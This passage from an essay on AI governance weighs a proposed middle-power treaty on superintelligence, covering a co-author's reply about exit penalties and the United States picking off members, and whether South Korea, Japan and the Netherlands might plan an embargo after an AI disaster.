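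One of the treaty's authors has replied online to the criticism that the United States could pick off members one at a time. The author conceded that the first version of the proposal had not fully dealt with this, and said a later one might add very heavy penalties for leaving. The author also thought economic measures could buy time for middle powers to develop a credible military deterrent. But the treaty would ultimately need leaders who believed that superintelligence would probably destroy their countries or make them permanently subject to a superpower. The United States would find it hard to bribe a government that believed this.

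That reply is logically sound, but it makes the treaty depend on a conviction that no government has yet shown in its export policy. Leicht notes that advocates have made little progress in persuading smaller countries to treat extinction risk as their main national priority. A serious AI disaster could lead South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to consider an embargo within days, and they would have to decide under pressure what to demand, whom to exempt and when to lift it. They could discuss those questions privately now without signing a treaty or threatening anyone.
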